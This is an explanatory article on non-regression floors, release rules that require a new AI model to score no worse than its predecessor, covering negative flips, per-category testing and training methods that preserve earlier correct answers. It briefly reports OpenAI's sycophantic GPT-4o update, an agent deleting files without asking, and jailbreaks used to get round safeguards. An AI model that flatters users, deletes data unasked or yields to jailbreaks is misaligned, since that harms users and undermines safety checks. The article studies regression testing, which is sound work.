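# Non-regression floors: requiring each new AI model to be no worse than the last

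## What is a non-regression floor?

A non-regression floor is a condition that an AI developer can set for releasing a new model. The new model must score no worse than an earlier one, within a small allowance, on each of a chosen set of measures. These might include the share of harmful requests the model refuses or the share of medical questions it answers correctly.

Developers face this decision often. *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, counts eight flagship models from Anthropic and six from OpenAI between the start of 2026 and 22 September, a combined average of one every 19 days. Releases within a single product line are further apart. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Opus 5 on 24 July and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, so Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were each the newest Opus for about eight weeks. Users switch to new models quickly. *Teams are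 moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports figures from the cloud platform Vercel that put the half-life of a model's use at about six weeks. If a new version does something worse than the old one, a large share of users will be exposed to it within a couple of months.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checks a new model, the candidate, before launch. Staff run it on evaluations, which are sets of test questions covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. In-house experts spend time talking to it. Safety evaluations, which can block a launch, check it against the company's "safety bar". Then a small group of users gets the candidate while everyone else keeps the old model, and the company compares ratings and usage. Some of the resulting scores and impressions are better than the old model's,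 and some are worse. A release rule determines whether the developer launches the candidate given these mixed results.

### The origin in software testing

The term "regression" comes from software engineering. According to *Regression Testing*, a section of Pezzè and Young's software-testing textbook, a new version regresses when it no longer correctly provides functionality that should have survived the change. Repairs often cause regressions. For example, a programmer might add a guard to an array to stop an overflow, and the guard then causes a failure in other code that uses the array. The simplest defence is to keep all the old tests and rerun them on each new version, which engineers call "retest all".

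Ordinary software gives the same output for the same input every time, so a test that passed yesterday and fails today points to a fault or an outdated test. But a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a test can pass on one run and fail on the next even when nobody has changed anything. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares this to the "flaky" tests that software engineers know.

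For a conventional program, any difference between the old output and the new one is a regression. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adapts this definition for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps using software tools. It runs each test many times and defines a regression as a new pass rate that is below the old one by more than a set amount. A non-regression floor has the same form. Comparing pass rates takes more runs, because a small number gives only a rough estimate. In one of Bhardwaj's examples, an agent has to pass at least 85% of the time, and it passes 45 runs out of 50. Its true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%, so the verdict is "inconclusive". The same 90% success rate over 200 runs is enough for a pass.

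Randomness isn't the only problem, because retraining can also change a model's behaviour almost anywhere, whereas a programmer edits particular lines of code. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) had five OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 generation label online comments and discussions as toxic or not, and treated each pair of models as a possible update. Across these updates, 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong, so an engineer who treated each one as a bug would never release a model.

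The old answer may also have been wrong. Yoo and Harman (2010), in *Regression Testing Minimisation, Selection and Prioritisation*, distinguish changes that leave a program's specification alone from changes that alter it. When the specification changes, some old tests become obsolete because the output they expect is no longer correct. Many model releases probably change the specification, at least in part. If a developer decides that its last model refused too many harmless questions about medicines, the old tests that counted those refusals as successes now penalise the improvement. Somebody has to go through the suite and decide which old results still deserve protection.

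Developers can still borrow the method. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes that firms keep a frozen set of important test cases and rerun it whenever the underlying model changes. The firm compares the results with earlier ones and ignores differences in wording. It counts new factual errors, weakened refusals and leaks of private data as regressions.

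### The rule and its rivals

Let *k* stand for a measure that the developer has decided to protect, scored so that higher is better. The developer releases the candidate only if, for every such *k*,

scoreₖ(candidate) ≥ scoreₖ(anchor) − marginₖ

The anchor is the earlier model whose score sets the floor. The margin is the largest drop below that score that the developer will accept. For a failure rate, where lower is better, the candidate's rate may be at most the anchor's rate plus the margin. The condition has to hold for every protected measure separately, so a large gain on one cannot make up for a loss on another.

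A developer could instead use a fixed limit, an absolute score that a model must reach regardless of how earlier models scored. Or it could use a weighted sum. It would multiply each score by a number that reflects its importance, add up the results, and release the candidate if its total is at least as high as the old model's.

Suppose the current model refuses 90% of harmful requests and solves 60% of a set of coding tasks. The floor has a margin of two points on each measure. The fixed limits are 92% for refusals and 50% for coding. The weighted sum weights each measure at one half, so the current model's total is 75. The developer has three candidates, and the rules give conflicting results for each one.

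| Model | Requests refused (%) | Coding tasks solved (%) | Floor: at least 88 and 58 | Fixed limits: at least 92 and 50 | Weighted sum: at least 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model (anchor) | 90 | 60 | sets the floor | fails | 75 |
| Candidate A | 89 | 59 | release | block | block (74) |
| Candidate B | 93 | 52 | block | release | block (72.5) |
| Candidate C | 84 | 75 | block | block | release (79.5) |

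Candidate A is slightly worse than the existing model at both tasks, but the margins allow it, and a developer might still want it if it were much cheaper to run. Candidate B refuses more harmful requests than the other two, yet the floor blocks it because it lost eight points on coding. That looks perverse if the rule is meant for safety, and the developer can fix it by leaving coding off the list of protected measures. Candidate C gains fifteen points on coding and loses six on refusals, and in a weighted score the gain outweighs the loss. To block C by adjusting the weights, the developer would have to count a point of refusals as worth more than two and a half points of coding and justify that ratio, whereas a floor blocks C without weighing one measure against the other.

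The fixed limits need none either, but someone has to justify the choice of 92%. They also permit a decline whenever the existing model is well above them. If that model refused 98% of harmful requests, a candidate that refused 93% would meet the fixed limit, but the non-regression floor would block any candidate below 96%. A developer can impose both conditions.

### What the rule leaves open

The formula leaves most of the decisions to whoever applies it. The natural anchor is the model that the candidate replaces, but it isn't always obvious which model that is. Sullivan (2026) points out in *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* that many of the releases in 2026 are cheaper variants of earlier flagships. Claude Opus 5.5 followed Opus 5 and costs about 40% less to run, and Anthropic says it matches a different flagship, Claude Fable 5.1, on most tasks. Opus 5 is the anchor if the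 product line matters, but a comparison with Fable 5.1 is more useful to a customer who switches from that model to save money.

The anchor could also be the best release so far, or a reference model that never changes. Suppose three successive releases scored 90, 94 and 92 on some measure, and the margin is two points. A new candidate at 91 passes against the latest release, where the floor is 90, but fails against the best, where the floor is 92. A candidate at 89 passes only against the first release, where the floor is 88. Resetting the floor from the score of each newly released model is called re-anchoring, and it can lower the floor as well as raise it.

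Some margin is nearly unavoidable. If a candidate is exactly as good as the anchor and the margin is zero, chance alone will put its measured score below the anchor's about half the time. With ten independent measures, it would clear all ten floors about once in a thousand attempts. But when failures are rare, even a small margin can allow a large relative increase in them. If the anchor wrongly answers 0.5% of harmful requests, a margin of one percentage point lets the developer release a model that answers 1.5% of them, three times as many.

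The choice of measures probably matters more than either, since a floor protects only what is measured. In April 2025 OpenAI released a sycophantic update to its GPT-4o model, which flattered users, endorsed their doubts and fuelled their anger. Its evaluation scores had generally looked good, and the users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy. It began to withdraw the update three days after finishing the rollout. A non-regression floor on the measures OpenAI had at the time would very likely have let the update through.

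Even on an established measure, whether a new model scores worse than the last can depend on the prompt. Ma and colleagues tried several prompts on each model. Between the March and June 2023 versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, accuracy on one set of comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with a bare instruction, but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with the same instruction plus two worked examples. A usable floor therefore has to specify the prompt along with the test set.

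Finally, the developer has to choose the level at which the floor applies. A floor on the overall average is easy to run, but a candidate can pass it while getting much worse at one kind of request if it improves enough on others. A floor on each test item forbids every negative flip, which is an item that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) observes that a developer can trivially reach zero negative flips by copying the old model, which improves nothing.

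Ma and colleagues recommend a level in between. They group the items into categories, or "slices", and fail the candidate only when its score on some slice changes by more than a threshold. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, take the same approach to software built on current models, and suggest the previous version's score as one possible threshold for each slice. Testing by slice seems the most sensible default, but the items in a slice should be similar in meaning, and the model should do consistently well or consistently badly on them. Muse and colleagues call building such slices automatically an open research problem. Small slices also give noisy scores, and adding more slices makes a good candidate more likely to fail one by chance.

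### The attraction and the doubt

The main attraction of a non-regression floor is that people don't have to agree on how safe a model must be. A fixed limit requires a number, and people who want 92% may argue for years with people who want 99.9%. A floor takes its number from a model already in use. Both sides can agree that the next model should not be worse, and they can check that by running both models on the same tests.

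The main doubt about a non-regression floor is that the previous model may not have been safe enough to serve as the baseline. In the table above, the existing model fails the fixed limit on refusals, so by that stricter standard the developer should never have released it. Candidate A passes only because it is compared with that model. A developer may have released its current model after weaker tests, or when fewer people relied on it. Equal scores also don't always mean equal danger. Two models may each answer one harmful request in ten, but if the newer one is more capable, its answers may do more harm.

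## How can a better average score hide new failures?

Two models with the same score can fail on different questions. A new model can score higher than the old one and still get many questions wrong that the old one got right. To find these new failures, a developer has to run both models on the same questions and compare the results question by question.

Each item has four possible outcomes. Both models may get it right, or both may get it wrong. If only the new model gets it right, the item is a positive flip. If only the old model gets it right, it is a negative flip. Yan and colleagues define the negative flip rate as the share of all test items that are negative flips, and the positive flip rate can be defined the same way.

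These two rates determine the change in accuracy. Let *b* be the share of items that both models get right, *p* the positive flip rate and *n* the negative flip rate. The old model's accuracy is *b* + *n*, and the new model's is *b* + *p*. Subtracting one from the other gives

new accuracy − old accuracy = *p* − *n*

Suppose a test has 1,000 items. The old model gets 800 right and the new one gets 830.

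| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Old model wrong | 70 | 130 | 200 |
| Total | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

The positive flip rate is 7% and the negative flip rate is 4%, so accuracy rises by three percentage points. But 40 of the 800 answers that used to be correct, or 5%, are now wrong.

The two scores aren't enough to calculate the 40 negative flips. A rise from 800 to 830 could involve anywhere from no negative flips to 170, the new model's total number of errors. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the new model would fail on 17% of the 800 items the old model got right, or 136. Yan and colleagues divide the actual number of negative flips by this expected number. They got about 30% for two training runs of the same image classifier, and the example here gives 29%.

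In *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, Zhang (2026) compared ways of getting a small model to decline multiple-choice questions about images when there is no valid answer. One method lowered accuracy on 5,626 ordinary questions by only 0.37 percentage points, but the model lost 62 correct answers while fixing 41 others. Seventeen of the lost answers were ones the model had only learned to get right in the previous round of training. A non-regression floor that allowed accuracy to drop by half a point would have passed this model despite these losses.

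### When users have learned what to trust

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) argue that once people have learned when to rely on a model, it matters which questions it gets wrong, not just how many. They imagine a doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy whether a patient will return to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust its predictions for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor still trusts its predictions for these patients, so some of them get the wrong care.

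To test the idea, the researchers built a web game in which paid online workers decided whether box-like objects were defective, with help from an AI system called Marvin. The true labels were random, so nobody could get better at the inspection itself. For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's recommendation or ask for a perfect calculation. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and the calculation earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a worker who always accepted would break even on average. Marvin's errors followed a pattern, such as "all blue squares", and workers could make money only by learning where it went wrong. A worker who knew the pattern perfectly would earn an average of 3.2 cents per object.

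Each worker judged 150 objects, and after the first 75, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For one group, the new errors fell within the old pattern. Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares, for example, so it was still right wherever workers had learned to trust it, and their results improved. For another group, the pattern changed, and Marvin began to fail on objects it used to get right. These workers did worse than if Marvin had stayed at 80%, because they had to relearn when it failed.

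Results settled after a while, so at least part of the damage was temporary. Marvin's errors were also easier to learn than those of most real systems, because they followed a rule based on features workers could see. Users of a chatbot probably have a much vaguer sense of where it fails, so an update would disrupt less learned trust, but users would also be less likely to notice the change.

Bansal and colleagues measure this problem with a compatibility score, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. In the worked example, it is 760 out of 800, or 95%. They trained classifiers to predict reoffending, loan default and death in hospital, using 200 records for the old versions and 5,000 for the new ones. The new version was better in all six comparisons, but compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%, so in the worst case the new version got wrong 60% of the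 cases the old one had got right. The old versions had very little training data, so compatibility would probably be higher for a mature product.

### How common are negative flips?

The early measurements came from image classifiers. Yan and colleagues trained the same network, ResNet-18, twice on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The two versions had almost identical error rates, 30.24% and 30.29%, yet the second misclassified 6.44% of the test photographs after the first had classified them correctly. A larger network, ResNet-50, cut the error rate to 25.85%, but the negative flip rate was still 4.89%. By the identity above, the upgrade must have corrected errors on about 9.3% of the photographs to lower the error rate by 4.4 points.

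Language models of that period behaved similarly. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021), Xie, Lai and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, on standard language tasks and then replaced it with other models. Changing only the random seed produced negative flip rates of 2.3% to 4.2% on four tasks. On a test of spotting duplicate questions, a larger version of BERT raised accuracy by 0.35 points but had a negative flip rate of 2.82%, eight times the gain. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) found that as many as three in ten of an updated model's errors were new.

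*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares five pairs of successive language models with publicly downloadable weights, released between December 2023 and April 2025. Each model answered each question once, with random word choice turned off. The table shows the results on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. "Lost" is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model gets wrong. These percentages are higher than negative flip rates, which divide the same losses by all questions.

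| Update | MMLU-Pro: change in accuracy (points) | MMLU-Pro: lost (%) | GSM8K: change in accuracy (points) | GSM8K: lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | +2.1 | 29.3 | +3.1 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | −0.6 | 29.1 | +4.8 | 8.1 |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | +1.8 | 28.3 | +12.7 | 23.6 |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | +8.2 | 27.4 | +9.2 | 4.2 |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | +14.2 | 24.7 | +35.6 | 4.9 |

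On MMLU-Pro, the updated models got wrong roughly 25% to 29% of the questions the old model had answered correctly, whether overall accuracy rose by 14 points or fell slightly. These newly missed questions made up 7% to 12% of all questions, a share called the negative flip rate.

Some of these losses are probably lucky guesses. The old models got only 28% to 42% of the MMLU-Pro questions right, and a model that guesses on a multiple-choice question will sometimes be right, while its successor guesses differently. The confidence data fit this explanation. In random pairs of one lost and one kept answer, the old model was less confident in the lost one 74% to 84% of the time. But on HumanEval, a programming test, the figure was only 44% to 64%, which is close to chance. That estimate is rough because each update lost only 10 to 17 answers on the test. Still, a developer can't assume that the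 old model was unsure of the answers an update breaks.

These are small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Sheng and Lu ran them without a separate reasoning phase. The flagship models of 2026 are far stronger, which limits how many negative flips they can have on an easy test. A model that gets 98% of a test right has a negative flip rate of at most 2%. Qwen2.5 already solved about nine in ten of the GSM8K problems, and Qwen3 failed only 2.6% of those. The rate can be much higher on tasks that the best models still often fail.

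Flips also matter when a customer moves to an older model to save money. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (October 2026) studies language models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search query. With one prompt, it reports a regression rate of 6.7% for the upgrade from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, while going back to Llama 3 lost 21.8% of the newer model's correct judgements. A different prompt gave much higher regression rates for nearly all the model families compared.

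However, a flip inside a system doesn't always make the user's answer worse. *RAGFlip* (2026) studies systems that search for relevant passages before answering a question. When a new search component lost a passage the old one had found, the final answer went from right to wrong in only 15% to 21% of cases. In most of the other cases, the system had already been answering incorrectly. A floor on the search component alone would therefore block some updates that do users little harm.

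### Losing resistance to attack

Negative flips can also affect a model's resistance to attack. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly to make a model fail, for instance by changing a photograph's pixels too little for a person to notice. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) define a robustness negative flip in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* as an item on which an attacker, making alterations within a set limit, could not fool the old model but can fool the new one. The attacker works out the alterations separately for each model.

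They used 2,000 test images to compare seven image classifiers that other researchers had trained to withstand such attacks. Even when the new model was more resistant on average, roughly 2% to 6% of the images were robustness negative flips, meaning that the attack fooled the new model but not the old one. In one pair, the error rate under attack fell from 41.55% to 40.65%, but 6.3% of the images were negative flips. These rates depend on the strength of the attack, since a stronger one might have fooled the old model on some of those images too.

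Protecting a model's answers on ordinary inputs doesn't protect its resistance to attack. In another pair, Angioni and colleagues retrained the new model with a method designed to reduce negative flips on ordinary inputs. The rate of these flips fell from 3.27% to 1.12%, and the ordinary error rate fell from 12.89% to 5.35%, but the error rate under attack rose from 40.65% to 84.05%. A developer with floors only on ordinary accuracy and ordinary flips would have considered this an excellent update.

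For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent is a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round the model's safeguards. Angioni and colleagues studied only images, but chatbots very likely have the same problem. A developer who replays the jailbreaks that failed against the old model learns only whether those prompts now work. To find out whether the new model has new weaknesses, testers have to search for fresh jailbreaks against it, with at least as much effort as they spent on the old model.

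### Average, category or item?

A floor on average accuracy allows any number of negative flips as long as positive flips make up for them. Whether this matters depends a lot on which items the new model breaks. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 items in the worked example are questions about drug doses, and the old model got 45 of them right. The new model breaks 20 of those 45 and fixes the 5 that the old model got wrong, so it gets 30 right. On the remaining 950 items, it breaks 20 and fixes 65.

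| Items | Old model right | New model right | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doses (50) | 45 (90%) | 30 (60%) | 20 |
| Everything else (950) | 755 (79%) | 800 (84%) | 20 |
| All (1,000) | 800 (80%) | 830 (83%) | 40 |

The candidate easily passes a floor on the average score but fails a floor on drug-dose questions, even one with a ten-point margin. If the 50 items were instead the ones in Swahili, the average would still rise, but the model would become much less useful to everyone who writes to it in Swahili.

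Real updates can be this lopsided. Xie and colleagues wrote tests of particular language skills, with 500 cases each, for models that decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. On one test that switched sentences between active and passive voice, the old BERT model failed 0.1% of cases, and its larger successor newly failed 90%. On a test that replaced words with synonyms, the old model failed none and the successor failed 42%. Models tended to pass or fail nearly all the cases in a test, and some results changed a lot with the random seed. Category floors are good at catching such concentrated failures.

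A floor on every item is stricter still, and with a large test set it would block almost any update. If each of 1,000 items has a 1% chance of becoming a negative flip, independently of the others, the chance of having none is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. All the rates above are higher than 1%. Even a retrained copy of the old model would fail, as the two versions of ResNet-18 show. Xie and colleagues first required zero negative flips, then relaxed this to a maximum rate because they considered zero too hard to guarantee in training.

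Zhang's experiment gives some idea of how much improvement a developer gives up to prevent the last few new errors. Zhang left the answering model unchanged and added a filter that replaced some of its answers with "none of the above". Without the filter, the model correctly declined 54.6% of the unanswerable questions. A filter set to lose no correct answers raised this to 61.9%. Allowing a loss of up to 0.5% raised it to 74.1%, and the filter lost 8 answers out of 5,626. At its default setting, the filter reached 92.2% and lost 298. Even the strictest setting lost correct answers on new questions with two other starting models, 2 with one and 4 with the other. A filter like this can only withhold answers, so reaching zero losses would probably be much harder with a fully retrained model.

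A floor on every item is more practical for a short list. If each of 50 protected items has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping from pass to fail, a candidate model would pass all of them about 95% of the time. Xie and colleagues suggest building a set of critical or high-stakes cases for this purpose, though they did not test a user-supplied set.

Attacks are one reason to require that a new model not regress on individual test prompts. Most users don't look for a model's failures, so the harm to them depends roughly on how often it fails. But someone who wants instructions for making a nerve agent needs only one prompt that works, and can then share it. In an average over a thousand prompts, that prompt counts for only 0.1% of the score. Preventing such a regression matters most when no known prompt worked on the old model, because one new failure then gives attackers something they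 did not have before. If several similar prompts already worked, one more makes less difference.

Failures that a developer has repaired after an incident are also good candidates for a floor. Examples might be a reply that encouraged a suicidal user, or an AI agent that deleted a customer's files without asking. Few people would dispute the right behaviour in such cases, and users may be relying on the repair. Bansal and colleagues' definition of a "locally compatible" update follows the same logic. It protects only the correct answers that a particular user has learned to trust, which is a much smaller set than everything the old model got right.

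Each item on such a list should represent a behaviour rather than one exact prompt. Otherwise the developer could train the model on that prompt until it passes, while a reworded version still causes the failure. Testing many wordings of each item, several times each, makes the item a small category with its own failure rate.

Item floors also don't catch cases the old model already got wrong. If it gave out the nerve-agent instructions, the new model can do the same without it counting as a negative flip. So for a failure serious enough to need its own floor, it seems better to require every new model to pass, whatever the old one did.

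## How can a new model be trained not to lose what the old one got right?

A developer can count negative flips after training and reject a candidate that has too many, but discarding a large training run is expensive. Several research groups have instead tried to prevent the flips during training. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce a "loss", a score for how far its outputs are from the desired ones. The usual loss compares the outputs only with the correct answers, so it doesn't depend on which questions an earlier model got right. Most of the methods below add a term that does.

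The obvious first attempt is to give more weight in training to the examples the old model got right. Yan and colleagues doubled the weight of every training photograph that the old model had classified correctly. When they retrained ResNet-18 on ImageNet, this lowered the negative flip rate only from 6.44% to 5.72%. On iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of species, the rate rose from 7.77% to 11.07%. They suspect that a weight large enough to have an effect makes the model memorise those photographs.

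### Copying the old model where it was right

A correct label gives only the final answer. The old model's output contains much more, because a classifier produces a raw score for every possible class, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest one. Training a new model to reproduce another model's outputs is called distillation. Plain distillation copies everything, including mistakes, so Yan and colleagues developed a version that copies mainly the old model's correct answers. They call it focal distillation. For a training photograph *x* with correct label *y*, the loss is

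loss(*x*) = −log *p*(*y* | *x*) + [α + β·*c*(*x*)] · *D*(*x*)

The first term is the usual one, and it shrinks as the new model gives a higher probability, *p*(*y* | *x*), to the correct label. *D*(*x*) is the distance between the two models' outputs, calculated as half the sum of the squared differences between their logits for each class. *c*(*x*) is 1 if the old model classified the photograph correctly and 0 if not. The weight on copying is therefore α + β where the old model was right and α where it was wrong.

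The table shows what happened when they trained a second ResNet-18 to replace one with an error rate of 30.24%.

| Training method | α | β | New model's error rate (%) | Negative flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 0 | 30.29 | 6.44 |
| Copying only where the old model was right | 0 | 1 | 31.52 | 5.25 |
| Plain distillation | 1 | 0 | 31.12 | 3.90 |
| Focal distillation | 1 | 5 | 30.47 | 2.35 |
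| Focal distillation, very strong | 1 | 20 | 33.55 | 6.94 |

Focal distillation removed almost two-thirds of the negative flips and raised the error rate by only 0.18 points. The best setting still copied the old model's mistakes, at a sixth of the weight it gave to correct answers. Copying only the correct answers did much worse. Yan and colleagues' explanation is that the new model has to be trained on the old one's behaviour on all the examples to reproduce it. The comparison isn't quite fair, because no run copied only the correct answers with a larger weight (α at 0 and a larger β), so the pull toward the old model may have been too weak.

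The trade-off is worse when the new model is a real improvement. In the upgrade from ResNet-18 to the larger ResNet-50, one version of focal distillation cut negative flips from 4.89% to 2.90%, but the error rate rose from 25.85% to 26.32%. Positive flips must then have fallen from about 9.3% to 6.8%, so the method gave up about 2.5 points of corrections to prevent about 2 points of new errors.

Focal distillation can raise the error rate far more if the old model was poor. *ELODI* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) tested an update on iNaturalist in which the old network, trained on half of the photographs of each species, had an error rate of 78.88%. An ordinary new network trained on all the photographs had an error rate of 35.95%. Focal distillation cut negative flips from 3.82% to 2.00% but raised the new network's error rate to 66.91%. Nobody would release that model, even though it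 would do well on a floor that counted only negative flips.

### Averaging out the luck of training

Yan and colleagues also found a way to reduce flips without using the old model to train the new one. They trained 16 copies of ResNet-18 from different random starting points and averaged their logits to form an ensemble, then built a second ensemble from another 16. The negative flip rate between the two ensembles was 1.70%, compared with 6.44% between two single networks. Ensembles are more accurate than single networks, but that explains only part of the difference. As they added networks, the flip rate kept falling after the error rate had levelled off.

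Zhao and colleagues explain this with some simple statistics. Take one photograph and one class. Each training run gives a slightly different logit, so the logits of many old-style networks are spread around a mean μ₁ with variance σ₁², and those of many new-style networks around μ₂ with variance σ₂². If the developer averages *m* networks on each side, the difference between the two averages has

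mean = μ₁ − μ₂ and variance = (σ₁² + σ₂²) / *m*

A flip happens when the logits move far enough to change which class comes first. If both standard deviations are 1, the difference between two single networks has a standard deviation of about 1.4, while the difference between two ensembles of eight has a standard deviation of 0.5, so large movements become rare. If both sides have the same design, the means are equal and flips should nearly vanish as *m* grows. If the designs differ, adding networks doesn't reduce μ₁ − μ₂ or the flips it causes. Zhao and colleagues tested the theory by training 256 copies of ResNet-18, and the observed differences between random ensembles fitted it well.

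Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern with the language model BERT. Ensembles of five models cut negative flips by 56% on average when the old and new models were both the standard size, but by only 21% when the new model was the larger version.

An ensemble of eight costs eight times as much to run, which rules it out for most products. ELODI pays the cost during training instead. The developer trains eight copies of the new network, averages their logits and then trains a single network to match the average. The loss is

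loss(*x*) = (1 − *w*) · [−log *p*(*y* | *x*)] + *w* · Σₖ (*z*ₖ − *e*ₖ)²

Here *z*ₖ is the single network's logit for class *k*, *e*ₖ is the ensemble's average logit for that class, and *w* is a weight, set to 0.8. The sum covers only the ten classes with the highest logits, because those are the ones likely to change order. The developer then discards the eight copies. Ideally, the old model was trained the same way. Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on the upgrade from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50.

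| Method | New model's error rate (%) | Negative flip rate (%) | New-style networks trained | Networks run per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 24.66 | 4.30 | 1 | 1 |
| Plain distillation from the old model | 28.38 | 3.20 | 1 | 1 |
| Focal distillation from the old model | 26.32 | 2.90 | 1 | 1 |
| ELODI | 23.10 | 2.11 | 9 | 1 |
| Ensembles of eight | 22.44 | 1.95 | 8 | 8 |

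The table is slightly unfair to focal distillation because the figures for that method are identical to those of Yan and colleagues, whose ordinary ResNet-50 had an error rate of 25.85% rather than 24.66%. Even allowing for this, ELODI is better on both measures. On the iNaturalist update, where focal distillation did so badly, ELODI had an error rate of 34.29% and a negative flip rate of 1.47%.

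ELODI also suits a developer who releases models often, because no model is tied to its predecessor. Across a series of three networks, the negative flip rate between any two was 2.0% to 2.3%, compared with 3.9% to 4.4% under ordinary training.

Training nine flagship language models to release one is very likely impractical, but developers could still use the method on the later, much cheaper stages of training. Zhao and colleagues tried this on a small scale by fine-tuning an already trained BERT, which means training it further, to sort news articles into four subjects. ELODI cut negative flips from 0.93% to 0.29%.

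The second term in ELODI's loss needs neither correct labels nor the old model. It removes flips caused by random variation between training runs, but not those caused by a change in design or data. If new training data leads all eight copies to make the same mistakes, their average will make them too.

### Putting a cap on losses

None of these methods lets a developer choose a flip rate in advance. Xie and colleagues start from the form that a non-regression floor would suggest: make the usual loss *L* as small as possible, on condition that the negative flip rate *R* is no higher than a cap *C*. Training can't use this condition directly. It works by making tiny adjustments and following whichever direction lowers the loss, and a tiny adjustment usually leaves the number of flips exactly the same. So they replace *R* with a smooth substitute, *S*, which measures how far the new model's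 probabilities are from the old model's. Then they turn the condition into a penalty and minimise

*L* − *a* · (*C* − *S*), which equals *L* + *a*·*S* − *a*·*C*

where *a* is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The last term, *a*·*C*, doesn't depend on the model at all. With *a* fixed, training gives the same result whether the cap is 1% or 10%, and what remains is distillation from the old model. The developer still has to measure the flip rate afterwards and, if it is too high, raise *a* and train again.

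Xie and colleagues applied the penalty only to training examples that the new model was getting wrong and the old one had got right. Averaged over seven language tasks, negative flips fell from 4.31% to 2.99% for an update between two standard BERT models, and from 4.57% to 2.91% for an update to the larger version. Accuracy rose by 1.7 and 1.3 points, respectively. Some of that gain may come from longer training, since the models with the penalty made six to eight passes through the data and the others four to six. But on one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, flips in the first update rose from 3.56% to 4.32%.

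A real cap is possible when the developer has only one number to set. Zhang's filter for declining questions with no valid answer, called ReFrain, is an example. It has three steps:

1. A simple formula takes the model's logits at the start of its answer, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds them up. A low total suggests that the question has no valid answer.
2. Zhang runs the model on 2,406 answerable questions kept aside for the purpose, and finds the highest threshold at which the filter would block no more correct answers than the budget allows. A budget of 0.5% allows 12.
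3. In use, the filter substitutes "none of the above" whenever the total is below the threshold.

Raising the threshold can only block more answers, so Zhang can find the right setting by counting. The filter adds almost no computation, because the model computes those logits anyway.

A budget of zero comes with a guarantee. The 2,406 questions fall into 183 groups, each about related images. If a new group is drawn in the same way, the chance that the filter blocks any correct answer in it is at most 1 in 184, or about 0.5%. The guarantee is weaker for a large test. At a 0.5% chance per group, at least one loss would be more likely than not across the 416 groups in Zhang's main evaluation, although none occurred with the main model. Budgets above zero have no comparable guarantee, and at a budget of 1% the filter lost 1.24% on the evaluation questions.

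Zhang then froze everything and tested the filter on science diagrams that had not been used to develop it. The model had answered 836 of 912 answerable questions correctly, and it kept all 836 at budgets of both zero and 0.5%. The share of unanswerable questions that it correctly declined rose from 21.7% to 41.8% at the zero budget and 66.1% at 0.5%. Training the model itself to decline raised that share to 71.0%, while losing 4 correct answers and fixing 5 wrong ones. On the main evaluation, though, the same training lost 140 correct answers and fixed 33 wrong ones. ReFrain is the safer choice for a developer who has promised not to lose correct answers, but it can never fix a wrong answer to an answerable question.

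Another option is to keep the old model running. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* proposes this for tasks whose output is a whole structure, such as the grammatical analysis of a sentence. The new model produces several candidate analyses, and the old model picks one. The developer then has to pay to run both models for as long as the product lasts.

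### Keeping resistance to attack

Focal distillation is the method that left the image classifier in the previous section's example much easier to attack. Angioni and colleagues tried it on ten updates, and every time the error rate under attack was higher than if they had installed the new model without it.

Their alternative, robustness-congruent adversarial training, runs the attack during training. For each training image, an algorithm looks for the small alteration *x′* that makes the loss as large as possible, and the model then learns from the altered image. The loss is

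loss = γ · *L*(*x′*) + α · *D*ₛ(*x′*) + β · *c*(*x′*) · *D*ₒ(*x′*)

*L* is the usual loss. *D*ₛ is the distance between the new model's outputs and those of a "source" model, which is the improved model that the developer already wants to install. *D*ₒ is the distance from the old model's outputs, and *c*(*x′*) is 1 only if the old model classified the altered image correctly. The three weights add up to 1. Focal distillation trains the new model to match the old one on every input, with more weight on those the old one got right. This loss instead trains it to match the source model on every input, and to match the old model only where the old model classified the altered image correctly.

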